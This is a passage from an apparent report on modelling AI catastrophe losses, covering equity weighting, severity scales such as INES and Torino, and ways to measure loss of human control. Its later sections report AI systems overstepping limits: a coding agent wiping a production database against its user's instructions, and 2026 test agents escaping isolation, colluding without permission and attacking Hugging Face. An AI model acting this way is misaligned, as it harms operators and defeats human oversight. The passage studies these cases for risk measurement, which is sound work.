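The last row shows an easy mistake to make. An elasticity of 0 means using the same VSL everywhere, as in the $10 million calculations for the six invented events. Deaths then already count equally, so applying equity weights as well would value a death in the poor country 20 times as much as one in the rich country.

*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) finds a similar turning point when regions have to share one carbon price. Under simplifying assumptions, the poorer region's preferred price is weighted by that region's share of the population when η is 1. The weight is larger when η is above 1 and smaller when η is below 1. When η is 0, the weight equals the region's share of wealth.

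The elasticity is uncertain. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, recommend that future work calculate how willingness to pay for health changes with income. Until then, they accept about 2% a year as a possible default for growth in the value of health, and they forecast that consumption per person will grow by 1.5% a year. These figures imply an elasticity of about 1.3. If the same elasticity held between countries, and η were 1, a death in the poor country would count 37% as much as one in the rich country. Someone who wants every death to count equally can avoid the problem by using one VSL and leaving deaths unweighted.

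### What governments do

Britain's official guidance allows analysts to weight losses by income but does not require it. To calculate a group's weight, HM Treasury divides the national median income by the group's median income, after adjusting for household size, and raises the result to the power 1.3. A group on half the national median gets a weight of about 2.5. Analysts who use weights must also show the unweighted figures. The guidance defines social value as value to UK residents, so its weights do not help compare a loss in Britain with one in Kenya.

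For discounting, the Treasury sets the same kind of parameter at 1.0. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both purposes and consider 1 to 1.5 plausible. Within Britain, adopting 1.25 would hardly matter, since the weight for a group on half the median would fall from 2.46 to 2.38. Between the two invented countries, moving from 1 to 1.5 raises the relative weight of a dollar from 20 to 89.

Germany applies weights across borders. Eser and colleagues multiply each country's climate damage by the ratio of German income to that country's income, which is equivalent to setting η = 1. They recommend a cost of €990 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 if future generations' welfare counts equally, and €345 if it counts for less. Umweltbundesamt's July update to these recommendations, *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026), keeps both values.

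The United States briefly allowed weights too. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (2023) replaced its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, with a version that let federal agencies weight costs and benefits by income. The office suggested an η of 1.4, which gives a group on half the US median income a weight of about 2.6. Agencies that used weights had to apply them to all costs and benefits. The office withdrew the 2023 version in early 2025 and restored the 2003 one. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026), by one of the eight official peer reviewers of the draft, still described the 2023 version as rescinded in February 2026.

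### How far weights can move a total

Climate economists have tested equity weights on a global harm more thoroughly than anyone has for AI. Prest and colleagues applied the 2023 US method to the social cost of carbon, which is the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They weighted each country in the GIVE climate-economy model by its income relative to the US median. With everything else held fixed, an η of 1.4 raised the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. Values of η between 1 and 1.5 multiplied it by about 4 to 10, and an η of 2 multiplied it by more than 25.

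The increase is this large because the US median income is above the 90th percentile of world incomes. Most people hurt by climate change therefore get a weight above 1, and someone in a country with a third of US income gets nearly 5. Germany's estimates aren't independent confirmation, because they also come from a version of GIVE and David Anthoff worked on both projects.

*Equity is more important for the social cost of methane than climate uncertainty* (Errickson, Keller and colleagues) reaches a similar conclusion for another greenhouse gas. An AI modeller could likewise spend months refining the estimated frequency of an event and then find that η matters more.

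Weights can turn a gain into a loss. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol found this for carbon emissions in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*. The same could happen when AI raises output but cuts wages. In the earlier example, workers lost $12 and owners gained $22 for every original $100 of GDP. Suppose each owner started with five times a worker's income. With workers' income as the reference and η = 1, the workers' loss counts as $12 and the owners' gain as $4.40. The weighted result is a loss of $7.60, even though GDP has risen by $10.

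### The case against weights

Distributional weights are subjective value judgements, as the American conservative campaign group CPAC objects, but so is giving every dollar a weight of 1. The practical objections are more serious. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, raise modelling and data challenges with the 2023 US guidance, and using weights in a catastrophe model would add several others.

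Weighting losses mixes destruction with redistribution. Suppose a faulty AI payments system moves $100 million from people in the rich country to people in the poor one, and nobody can recover it. The unweighted loss is zero. With η = 1 and a $15,000 reference, the rich country's loss counts as $25 million and the poor country's gain as $500 million, so the failure appears in the model as a $475 million benefit. Some readers may agree that it is a benefit, but they should be able to see that it comes entirely from a transfer.

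Within one country, critics can add that taxes and benefits help poorer people better than safety rules do. This argument is weaker between countries, which share no tax system. Eser and colleagues say weights would be unnecessary if whoever caused the damage immediately compensated the victims, but they don't consider that realistic.

The total also depends on the reference income. Suppose $4,500 billion of the $5 trillion loss from event C, the AI-assisted pathogen release, falls on the rich country and $500 billion on the poor one. At C's frequency of 0.002, that averages $9 billion and $1 billion a year, leaving deaths aside. A safety measure that the rich country pays for would prevent C at a cost of $12 billion a year. With η = 1, the results are:

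| Reference income | Weighted loss prevented per year | Weighted cost per year | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $29bn | $12bn | 2.4 |
| $15,000 | $7.25bn | $3bn | 2.4 |
| $3,000 | $1.45bn | $0.6bn | 2.4 |
| No weights | $10bn | $12bn | 0.8 |

The weighted loss varies by a factor of 20 across the references, but the decision stays the same. Prest and colleagues compare choosing a reference to choosing a unit, which makes no difference as long as every cost and benefit uses it. But comparing a weighted loss with an unweighted budget can make the decision depend on the reference. With an unweighted budget of $12 billion, the measure would be approved only under the $60,000 reference.

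Weights are the wrong tool for an insurer. If its policies require it to pay $3 billion after event A, the defective model update, it owes that amount whatever its customers earn. A weighted exceedance curve can't show how much capital the insurer needs or what a government backstop would cost.

### Reporting losses by group

The alternative is to report unweighted losses separately for each country and income group. Here is an invented breakdown of D, the slow harm from faulty decision systems, which affects 2 million people.

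| Group | People affected | Average income | Economic loss | Loss as share of a year's income | Insured loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country, higher incomes | 0.3 million | $90,000 | $3.6bn | 13% | $1.5bn | 1,000 |
| Rich country, lower incomes | 0.7 million | $20,000 | $5.6bn | 40% | $0.5bn | 3,000 |
| Poor country | 1 million | $3,000 | $0.8bn | 27% | $0 | 6,000 |

The poor country has 8% of the economic loss and 60% of the deaths. The protection gap falls mostly on the rich country's poorer group, which has $5.1 billion of losses that insurance doesn't cover. D's totals of $10 billion and 10,000 deaths don't show how these losses are distributed.

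Readers can also apply their own weights to the table. With η = 1 and a $15,000 reference, the economic losses become $0.6 billion, $4.2 billion and $4 billion. Using the rich country's average income of $60,000 for both of its groups would cut their combined weighted loss from $4.8 billion to $2.3 billion, because it would treat people on $20,000 as if they had $60,000. Prest and colleagues acknowledge that their own country-level weights have this limitation, and say finer weights would probably raise their estimates.

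A table like this doesn't rank events. If D hurts poorer people and A costs richer people more money, someone still has to decide which is worse. So a government that cares about distribution should also ask for the weighted total at two or three values of η. But the modeller should store the losses by group and apply the weights only when reporting results, as with the VSL.

The hard part for AI is estimating each group's losses. GIVE estimates heat deaths, energy costs and damage from rising seas country by country, and farm losses for 16 regions. AI modellers have much less data. Surveys of who uses AI can help with event A, where the companies that rely on a model lose revenue. They are a poor guide to event D, because someone who loses benefits to a faulty system may never have used AI. For that event, modellers need to know which benefit offices, hospitals and banks let AI make decisions,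 whose cases they handle, and whether staff could take over.

Death records are often worst where incomes are lowest, as gaps in African data showed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Equity weights also magnify errors in estimates of poor countries' economic losses. With η = 1 and a $15,000 reference, a $100 million error in the poor country's loss changes the weighted total by $500 million, while the same error in the rich country's loss changes it by $25 million.

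## Severity scales for harms without a unit

Equity weights, like the VSL, need a number of dollars or deaths to multiply, and some harms have no such number. If AI-generated propaganda leads a court to annul an election, the cost of holding the vote again is a poor measure of the harm. A modeller can still judge that an annulled election is worse than a delayed count. An ordinal scale records such judgements as ranked levels, but adding or averaging those levels is not meaningful.

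### What a ranking allows

The control levels in the invented event set are an ordinal scale. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but it isn't necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual test for such scales in 1946. Any renumbering that keeps the levels in order is just as good as the original, so a conclusion is sound only if it holds under every such renumbering.

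Renumbering the levels of a severity scale can change which company has the worse average, even if the levels stay in the same order. Suppose one company's AI causes two incidents at level 3, and another company's causes one at level 1 and one at level 4. The first company averages 3 and the second 2.5, so the first looks worse. If level 4 is renumbered as level 10, the second company's average rises to 5.5, and it looks worse instead. If the four original levels stood for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, the first company's AI would have caused 2,000 deaths and the second's 10,010.

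Multiplying a level by a frequency fails for the same reason. On the control scale, event D (the slow harm from faulty decision systems) scores 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, while F (human extinction) scores 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005. D appears 100 times as serious as extinction only because the top level is numbered 5 rather than 5 million.

A modeller can still draw an exceedance curve from a severity scale, because this only requires knowing which events reach each level. Events E and F reach control level 4 or higher at a combined rate of 0.0011 a year, or once in 909 years, and this rate doesn't depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. The modeller can also find the median level. But the average annual loss can't be calculated, and the slope of the curve has no meaning, because the distance between levels is arbitrary.

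### Risk matrices

Many organisations put severity levels in a grid with likelihood levels and read off a priority from each square. For example, the cyber risks page of the UK government's national risk register, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber* (2023), sets five impact levels, from minor to catastrophic, against five likelihood bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. These grids are simple, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise them most when they have little or no data. AI modellers will probably be tempted to use them for the same reason.

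Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One cause is that very different risks can land in the same square. If the British bands are yearly and the top impact level means at least a million deaths, event C, the AI-assisted pathogen release, shares a square with event F because both have a yearly probability below 0.2%. Yet C kills an average of 10,000 people a year, compared with 820,000 for F.

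A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Cox found that it can do worse than a random ranking when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his argument, describes this pattern as quite common. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as low. The matrix rates a hazard "low" if both are low and "medium" if one is high.

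| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Severity is a true quantity here, so it can be multiplied by frequency, yet the largest risk gets the lowest rating. AI events may well follow this pattern, with defective updates common and engineered pandemics rare. A modeller who already has a frequency for each event doesn't need a matrix. It is better to keep frequency as a number and severity as a level, and draw the curve.

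### The nuclear scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the best-known severity scale for technological accidents, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The IAEA's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* classes levels 1 to 3 as incidents and levels 4 to 7 as accidents. Raters consider an event's effect on people and the environment, the damage to radiological barriers and control inside the site, and the failure of "defence in depth", the layers of precautions that should prevent an accident. They give the event the highest level it reaches on any of these three criteria.

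This worst-of-three rule stops a mild result on one criterion from diluting a bad one on another. It also hides which kind of harm produced the rating. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island got a 5 because much of the reactor core melted, although little radiation reached the public. A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, also got a 5. Scavengers there had opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died.

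The defence in depth criterion measures how close an event came to being an accident, so an event can score up to 3 on it without harming anyone. This is useful to an inspector but awkward for a modeller, because it mixes the chance of harm with the amount.

According to the IAEA, each INES level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns against treating this ratio as strict, since only some of the criteria are logarithmic. The warning seems right, because "ten times as much" has a clear meaning for escaped radiation but not for the failure of a safety procedure. If the ratio were strict, INES would be more than an ordinal scale, and a modeller could convert its levels into amounts and add them.

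The Fukushima accident in 2011 exposed other weaknesses. Japan's regulator rated it 4 on 12 March, 5 on 18 March and 7 on 12 April. The last increase came mostly from better estimates of radiation that had already escaped, but to many people the accident seemed to have suddenly become much worse.

Level 7 also has no upper limit. It put Fukushima level with Chernobyl, although early estimates of Fukushima's release were only 7% to 12% of Chernobyl's, a gap of about one full step on a tenfold scale. The geophysicist David Smythe proposed an open-ended alternative that year:

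magnitude = log₁₀(20 × R)

R is the radioactivity released into the air, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or the equivalent. With those early estimates, the formula gives Chernobyl 8.0 and Fukushima about 7. This restores the difference between them, but it counts only the release. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette looked at financial damage instead, and calculated that Fukushima would need a level between 10 and 11 for INES to match the cost of nuclear accidents.

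### Why an asteroid's rating rose and fell

Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how much to worry about an asteroid. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the energy it would release. Levels 8 to 10 are only for collisions that are certain.

Asteroid 2024 YR4, then estimated to be 40 to 90 metres wide, reached level 3 on the Torino scale in late January 2025, after the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Further observations then brought it close to zero, and within a week the asteroid was back at level 0. The level fell only because the probability fell, since an impact would have been just as destructive at the end of February as at the start.

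That makes Torino useful as a public warning but unsuitable as an axis for an exceedance curve. Suppose a similar scale puts event C at level 6, and a safety measure then cuts C's frequency from 0.002 to 0.0002, which lowers its rating to level 3. C would disappear from the curve at level 6, even though a release would still kill 5 million people. The curve's height already reflects the lower frequency, so lowering the level too counts the same improvement twice. A scale on the loss axis must therefore measure severity alone.

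Specialists compare asteroids on the Palermo scale, which has a formula:

Palermo value = log₁₀(P ÷ (f × T)), with f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it, E is its energy in megatons, and f is how many impacts of at least that energy happen each year on average. A value of 0 means the risk from the asteroid equals the background risk from all others of its size or larger between now and the possible impact. When the risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked, P was 0.031 and T was 7.8 years. If E was 8 megatons, f was about 0.0057 a year and the value was −0.16, which means the risk was roughly 70% of the background risk.

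Unlike Torino levels, Palermo values are evenly spaced, and each extra point means ten times the risk relative to the background. But they still combine probability with energy. An asteroid gains a point if its impact becomes ten times as likely, or if it turns out to carry about 18 times as much energy. A modeller who needs a loss axis should use the energy alone.

The Palermo approach could still help explain a result. If natural pandemics as deadly as C happen about once in 50 years, C's frequency of 0.002 per year is a tenth of the background rate, which gives a Palermo value of −1.

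### Rating the attack on Jaguar Land Rover

The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre rates cyber incidents from 1 to 5 without considering their probability. The insurance industry set up the Centre as a non-profit, and it launched publicly in February 2025. It places each incident on a grid by total financial loss and by the number of organisations that each lost £1,000 or more in their UK operations (Infosecurity Magazine, *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*). An incident that costs over £5 billion and affects more than 136,000 organisations, or about 5% of registered UK businesses, is a Category 5 (IT Brew, *UK’s CMC to rank cyber incident severity*, 2025).

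Press accounts also disagree about the minimum loss for a review. Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* puts it at £100,000, while a lawyer quoted by IT Brew refers to events over £100 million, which is more plausible for a scale of national incidents. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) wrongly describes the second axis as the number of citizens affected. A model that uses the scale should take its thresholds from the Centre's own matrix.

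The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) began in late August 2025 and stopped production for five weeks. In October, the Centre rated it Category 3 and estimated that it cost £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected 5,000 businesses. BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts* reports the assumptions behind the cost estimate, which excluded any ransom. JLR hadn't disclosed the type of attack.

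The Centre's rating of the JLR attack was less sensitive to error than its loss estimate. NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), from a car dealers' association, places the attack in a band from £1 billion to £5 billion, so the estimate could have been wrong by several hundred million pounds without changing the financial band. The same was true of the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op earlier that year. The Centre estimated a loss of £270 million to £440 million and the retailers cited £506 million, but either figure fits a band of £100 million to £1 billion. This is an advantage for AI, where early loss estimates will be rough. The drawback is that a £1.1 billion incident and a £4.9 billion one fall in the same band.

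Combining two measures of size in one category can also hide how large the financial loss is. After the retail attacks, CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* reported that the Centre distinguished "narrow and deep" events from "shallow and broad" ones such as the CrowdStrike outage. The JLR attack was also narrow, since the company itself bore more than half the cost, yet the Centre rated it Category 3, the same rating it had given the CrowdStrike outage in a trial. If the invented event A, the defective model update, happened entirely in Britain, its loss of about £15 billion would be three times the top financial threshold, but its 1,000 companies would be less than 1% of the 136,000. It might therefore fall short of Category 5, and a curve drawn by category would then understate the financial loss.

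The Centre also leaves out effects on individuals. In 2024, an attack on the blood-testing company Synnovis forced London hospitals to cancel appointments and procedures, and the Centre put the attack in Category 2. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the committee that decides the ratings, said it was still one of the most impactful recent attacks on the UK because it affected people beyond the financial cost. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, has a separate scale that considers loss of life. That scale runs in the opposite direction, with Category 1 as the worst, so anyone combining the two sets of ratings has to reverse one of them.

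Such ratings could soon determine who pays for losses. Leiserson suggests that insurers could exclude Category 5 incidents, or that a government backstop could start at a set category. An independent body would issue the rating soon after the event, and the Centre aims to publish within 30 days. But if the trigger were £5 billion, raising an estimate from £4.9 billion to £5.1 billion could shift billions of pounds in losses from one party to another, so both sides would have an incentive to dispute the estimate.

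### Severity scales for AI

In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published definitions that amount to a short severity scale. An AI incident causes harm. A serious incident causes a death, serious damage to health, or comparable harm to infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. An AI disaster disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources. The OECD uses separate terms, hazard and serious hazard, for events that could have caused harm but didn't, which avoids the confusion that defence in depth creates in INES.

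Three levels are too few for a catastrophe model. C and F would both be rated disasters, and D would probably be rated a serious incident, the same as an accident with a single death. The word "cope" also leaves much to the rater's judgment. A large number of false benefit decisions might overwhelm a small town's courts but cause little difficulty for a national government.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reported incidents and rate their severity for several kinds of harm. This lets researchers rate a large archive quickly and keep different harms separate. But news reports often omit the number of people affected, and a language model can give the same wrong rating every time. Researchers need to compare its ratings with those of people who have investigated the incidents.

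Most legal schemes don't have severity levels. The incident definitions in California's and the EU's laws only determine whether a company must report an incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels, High and Critical, but they rank capabilities. Treating a Critical model as a Critical loss would therefore repeat the Torino mistake.

As of early October 2026, we had found no published figures on how often raters agree about the severity of AI incidents. Until someone publishes them, a one-level difference between two incidents' ratings is weak evidence that the higher-rated one was worse.

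### Building a scale

A modeller will probably have to build a new scale for each harm that lacks a unit. Threats to democratic processes, which the EU's code of practice lists among its systemic risks, are one example.

| Level | What happens to a national election |
|---|---|
| 1 | False AI-made material spreads widely, but the vote goes ahead as planned |
| 2 | Officials postpone or repeat the vote in part of the country |
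| 3 | A court annuls the national result, and people vote again within a year |
| 4 | Competitive elections stop, but resume within 20 years |
| 5 | Competitive elections stop for more than 20 years |

Each level describes something people could check afterwards. "Severe damage to public trust" would be much harder to check, and raters would disagree about it along political lines. A real case helps to define a level. For example, Romania's 2024 presidential election is a level 3 because the constitutional court annulled the first round that December after allegations of online manipulation, and the country voted again in May 2025.

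The scale covers only one kind of harm. If rioters killed 50 people after the annulled vote, those deaths would belong in the column for deaths. If the scale included them, readers couldn't tell whether a 4 meant an annulled vote or a massacre.

When modellers describe each level concretely, they sometimes find that the harm has a unit after all. Levels 2 to 5 mostly follow how long voters lose their say, so a modeller could replace them with a number of years, which can be added and averaged. This would be worth trying, though a year without elections may not be equally bad everywhere.

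The next step is to give the same incident descriptions to several raters who can't consult each other. Simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose two raters each put 80 of 100 incidents at level 1 and 20 at level 2, and agree on 80 of them. They would agree on 68 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.375

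A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.375 is poor. The two raters agreed on only 10 of the 30 incidents that either of them rated level 2. The test should also include invented disasters, because nearly all real incidents are at the bottom of the scale and can't show whether raters would agree about the top.

Once the levels are usable, the modeller can estimate how likely an event is to reach each one. If serious AI-driven interference happens once every two years, and 10% of cases reach level 3 or higher, 1% reach level 4 or higher and 0.1% reach level 5, the annual rates are 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, or once in 20, 200 and 2,000 years. The calculation multiplies frequencies by probabilities and does no arithmetic on the level numbers. The modeller should store a description of each event with its level, so that anyone who revises the scale can rate the event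 again.

The top of the scale needs the most care. The 20-year line between levels 4 and 5 is arbitrary, but it separates a loss that many people would live to see reversed from one that may be permanent. A scale for deaths that stopped at "a million or more" would not make this distinction. Events C and F (human extinction) would share the top level, and C would account for 95% of that level's rate. If the frequency of human extinction doubled, the return period at the top level would fall only from 476 years to 455.

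## Measuring loss of human control

The control levels in the invented event set need concrete descriptions, like those on the election scale. Before writing them, a modeller has to decide whether losing control of AI systems is a loss in itself or only a cause of losses.

### A cause of loss or a loss in itself

On one view, losing control of an AI system matters only because of the harm it causes, just as brake failure in a car matters because it can cause a crash. A model that already counts deaths, illness and lost output would then need no separate column for loss of control. California's law roughly fits this view, since it treats an AI model evading control as one way that deaths, injuries and property damage can happen.

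On the other view, people have an interest in directing the institutions they live under, whatever the results. Many people would object to a power grid run well by AI systems that nobody could overrule, much as they would object to a competent government they couldn't vote out. A model that counted only consequences would assign no loss to the loss of control over the grid.

Some of those objections fit the first view. Someone who fears that the grid will fail next year, with nobody able to step in, is worried about future deaths and lost output, which a model could include by simulating more years. The two views would disagree only if the systems were certain to run the grid well forever, and nobody can promise that. Few models simulate enough years to capture the later harm, so a regulator has a reason to record control separately on either view.

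Loss of control can safely be recorded separately, but adding it to the other losses can count the same disaster twice. Suppose one team lists event E, the reversible loss of control over infrastructure, under "loss of control", and another team lists it under "infrastructure failures". Both teams give it a frequency of 0.001 per year and an economic loss of $1,000 billion. Adding the two entries doubles E's calculated average annual loss from $1 billion to $2 billion, and makes losses of at least $1,000 billion appear to happen once in 250 years instead of once in 333.

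A modeller can also count part of E's loss twice by putting a dollar value on lost control. Suppose $200 billion of E's economic loss is the cost of replacing the AI systems that no longer obey their operators. If the modeller enters that $200 billion again as the value of lost control, E's loss rises from $1,000 billion to $1,200 billion. E should have one row in the event set, with separate columns for economic loss, deaths and control level. A government that has to weigh these measures against each other can ask what dollar value on lost control would change its decision.

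### What the definitions cover

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), instead describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". The newer wording is better for a modeller because it clearly includes losses that people could reverse at great expense, and an expense can be estimated. But the definition gives no figure for "extremely costly".

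The EU's code of practice defines loss of control much more broadly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes its definition, which covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code doesn't require the loss to be hard to reverse.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) test the two definitions on real cases. In one, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the EU definition covers this case, but the Safety Report's doesn't, because the user regained control easily. Stix and colleagues argue against the literal reading, since the code limits systemic risks to those that could significantly affect the EU market and spread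 at scale. That is a good legal argument, but a modeller may still want to record the database case, because small failures are the only ones anybody has observed.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the harm, of which eight were bounded and four were strict.

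They grade each scenario on severity and persistence, which is a sensible pair. But they estimate both from the scenario's economic cost, using the same dollar figure twice, so the second axis adds no information. The score on each axis is

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Deviations are events that score below 62, which corresponds to a loss of about $1.4 billion. The dollar figure is a 2011 US government threshold for national-level cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. The formula gives event B, the AI-enabled malware, a score of 79 and event E a score of 81, although people would find it far harder to regain control in E. Event D, the slow harm from faulty decision systems, scores 68, so it counts as bounded loss of control even if staff could switch the systems off in an afternoon. Stix and colleagues call their graph experimental and invite better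 methods.

The dollar figure would be most misleading for a permanent loss of control that people survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that an irreversible loss of control could leave humanity marginalised rather than extinct. The economy in such a world might be larger than today's.

The measure below counts only AI systems that keep operating outside human direction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the term more broadly, arguing that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption is enough. If B's malware disabled a grid's control room, for example, the operators would have lost control of the grid even though nothing else was running it. This broader use is reasonable, but it would count every large blackout as a loss of control. The columns for dollars and deaths cover disabled equipment instead.

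### When control slips away slowly

E starts on a particular day, so it fits in an event set. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower loss, in which existing trends and incentives gradually reduce people's influence over the main systems of society. This requires neither a hostile AI system nor a single breakthrough. People could keep all their formal authority. For example, ministers might still sign every law, but on advice they couldn't check and couldn't reject without serious consequences.

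*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a loss of control in which companies replace workers with AI until many people can't afford basic necessities. Many AI systems contribute, and no single event defines the loss. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their grades because it is so uncertain, though they accept that people may struggle to say when they lost control.

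A catastrophe model needs a date and a yearly frequency, but if people lose control gradually, the date depends on the threshold the modeller chooses. Suppose people can effectively change 90% of important public decisions today, and the share falls by three percentage points a year. It would fall below 50% in about 13 years and below 30% in about 20, and the modeller could define either as the loss of control.

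The decline also might not continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. A financial crash or an election driven by public anger could lead people to take back decisions from AI partway through the decline. A modeller should give such reversals a yearly probability instead of assuming a steady decline.

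An auditor can test whether officials with formal authority over decisions also influence them. An official who signs off 2,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. The auditor could insert 100 recommendations known to be wrong. If officials reject 95 of them, they still direct the outcome, but if they reject only five, their authority is mostly nominal. Repeating the test every year would show a trend, which should be reported beside the exceedance curve rather than plotted on it.

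### Building the levels

Four facts describe a loss of control well enough for most purposes:

- its scope, meaning which systems or functions operate outside human direction
- how long it lasts before control returns
- what it costs people to regain control
- whether they can regain it at all

A modeller should store the scope, duration, cost and recoverability of each event. The levels below use all of these except duration, because a harmless system that nobody notices for a year isn't necessarily worse than a seized power grid that operators recover in a week. A critical function is a service such as electricity, payments or hospital care.

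| Level | What happens to human direction | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI systems may fail or do harm, but people can direct and stop them | A, C |
| 1 | Systems act outside human direction, and people can stop them by ordinary means once they notice | B, D |
| 2 | Systems continue after someone has tried to stop them, but no critical function is outside human direction | None |
| 3 | A critical function operates outside human direction, and people regain it for less than $100bn | None |
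| 4 | Regaining it costs $100bn or more, or people never regain part of it | E |
| 5 | People permanently lose direction of most critical functions | F |

The $100 billion line is arbitrary, and a small country would need a lower one.

B is at level 1, assuming that its malware keeps spreading after the criminals lose contact with it and that companies can remove it with ordinary security tools. If the criminals directed the malware throughout, B would be at level 0 despite doing $500 billion of damage. D is at level 1 because staff could switch off the faulty systems but didn't know they needed to. E is at level 4 because it costs $200 billion to reverse. F, human extinction, is at level 5 because nobody is left to direct anything. Its level doesn't count as additional harm beyond the 8.2 billion deaths already in the table.

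Events at level 1 or higher occur once in 14 years (0.0711 a year), and events at level 4 or higher occur once in 909 years. Read literally, the EU definition starts at about level 1, while the 2026 Safety Report's starts at about level 4, so the choice between them changes the frequency of "loss of control" by a factor of 65.

These levels aren't interchangeable with other scales that use the same numbers. For example, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes warning levels from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, that also run from 0 to 5, but a warning can be serious before any loss occurs.

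### Control-hours

Electricity companies measure outages in customer-hours. If 100,000 customers lose power for three hours, the outage is 300,000 customer-hours. A modeller can measure control in a similar way:

control-hours = share of a critical function outside human direction × hours

Suppose that in E, AI systems run 40% of a region's electricity supply against their operators' instructions for 30 days, or 720 hours. The total is 0.4 × 720 = 288 control-hours. If operators instead regained the supply at a steady rate over the 30 days, the average share would be 20% and the total would be 144 control-hours.

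Unlike levels, control-hours can be added and averaged. At E's frequency of 0.001, the average is 0.288 control-hours a year. Control-hours also capture the case where a grid runs well but no longer responds to its operators, which economic loss would miss. Because the power stays on in that case, someone has to test whether operators still have control. One way is a drill in which operators try to override the AI at each power station and record the share of capacity where they fail.

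Some very different losses come to the same number of control-hours. Losing control of the whole supply for 12 days also comes to 288 control-hours, and so does losing control of 1% of it for more than three years. Most governments would much prefer the 1% loss. Control-hours for different functions also shouldn't be added together unless someone can say how many hours of lost control over payments are as bad as one hour of lost control over hospitals.

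The method fails for permanent loss because the total depends on where the modeller stops counting. If operators never regain the 40%, they lose 3,504 control-hours every year, which adds up to 35,040 over ten years and 350,400 over a century. Even a 1% chance of E becoming permanent would make its expected loss about 636 control-hours with a ten-year limit and 3,789 with a 100-year limit. Permanent losses therefore need a separate column and separate treatment in the tail.

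### The agent incidents of 2026

Three sets of incidents in 2026 give the measure a first test. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR looked only at dates that OpenAI had chosen, and its data missed a small part of the activity.

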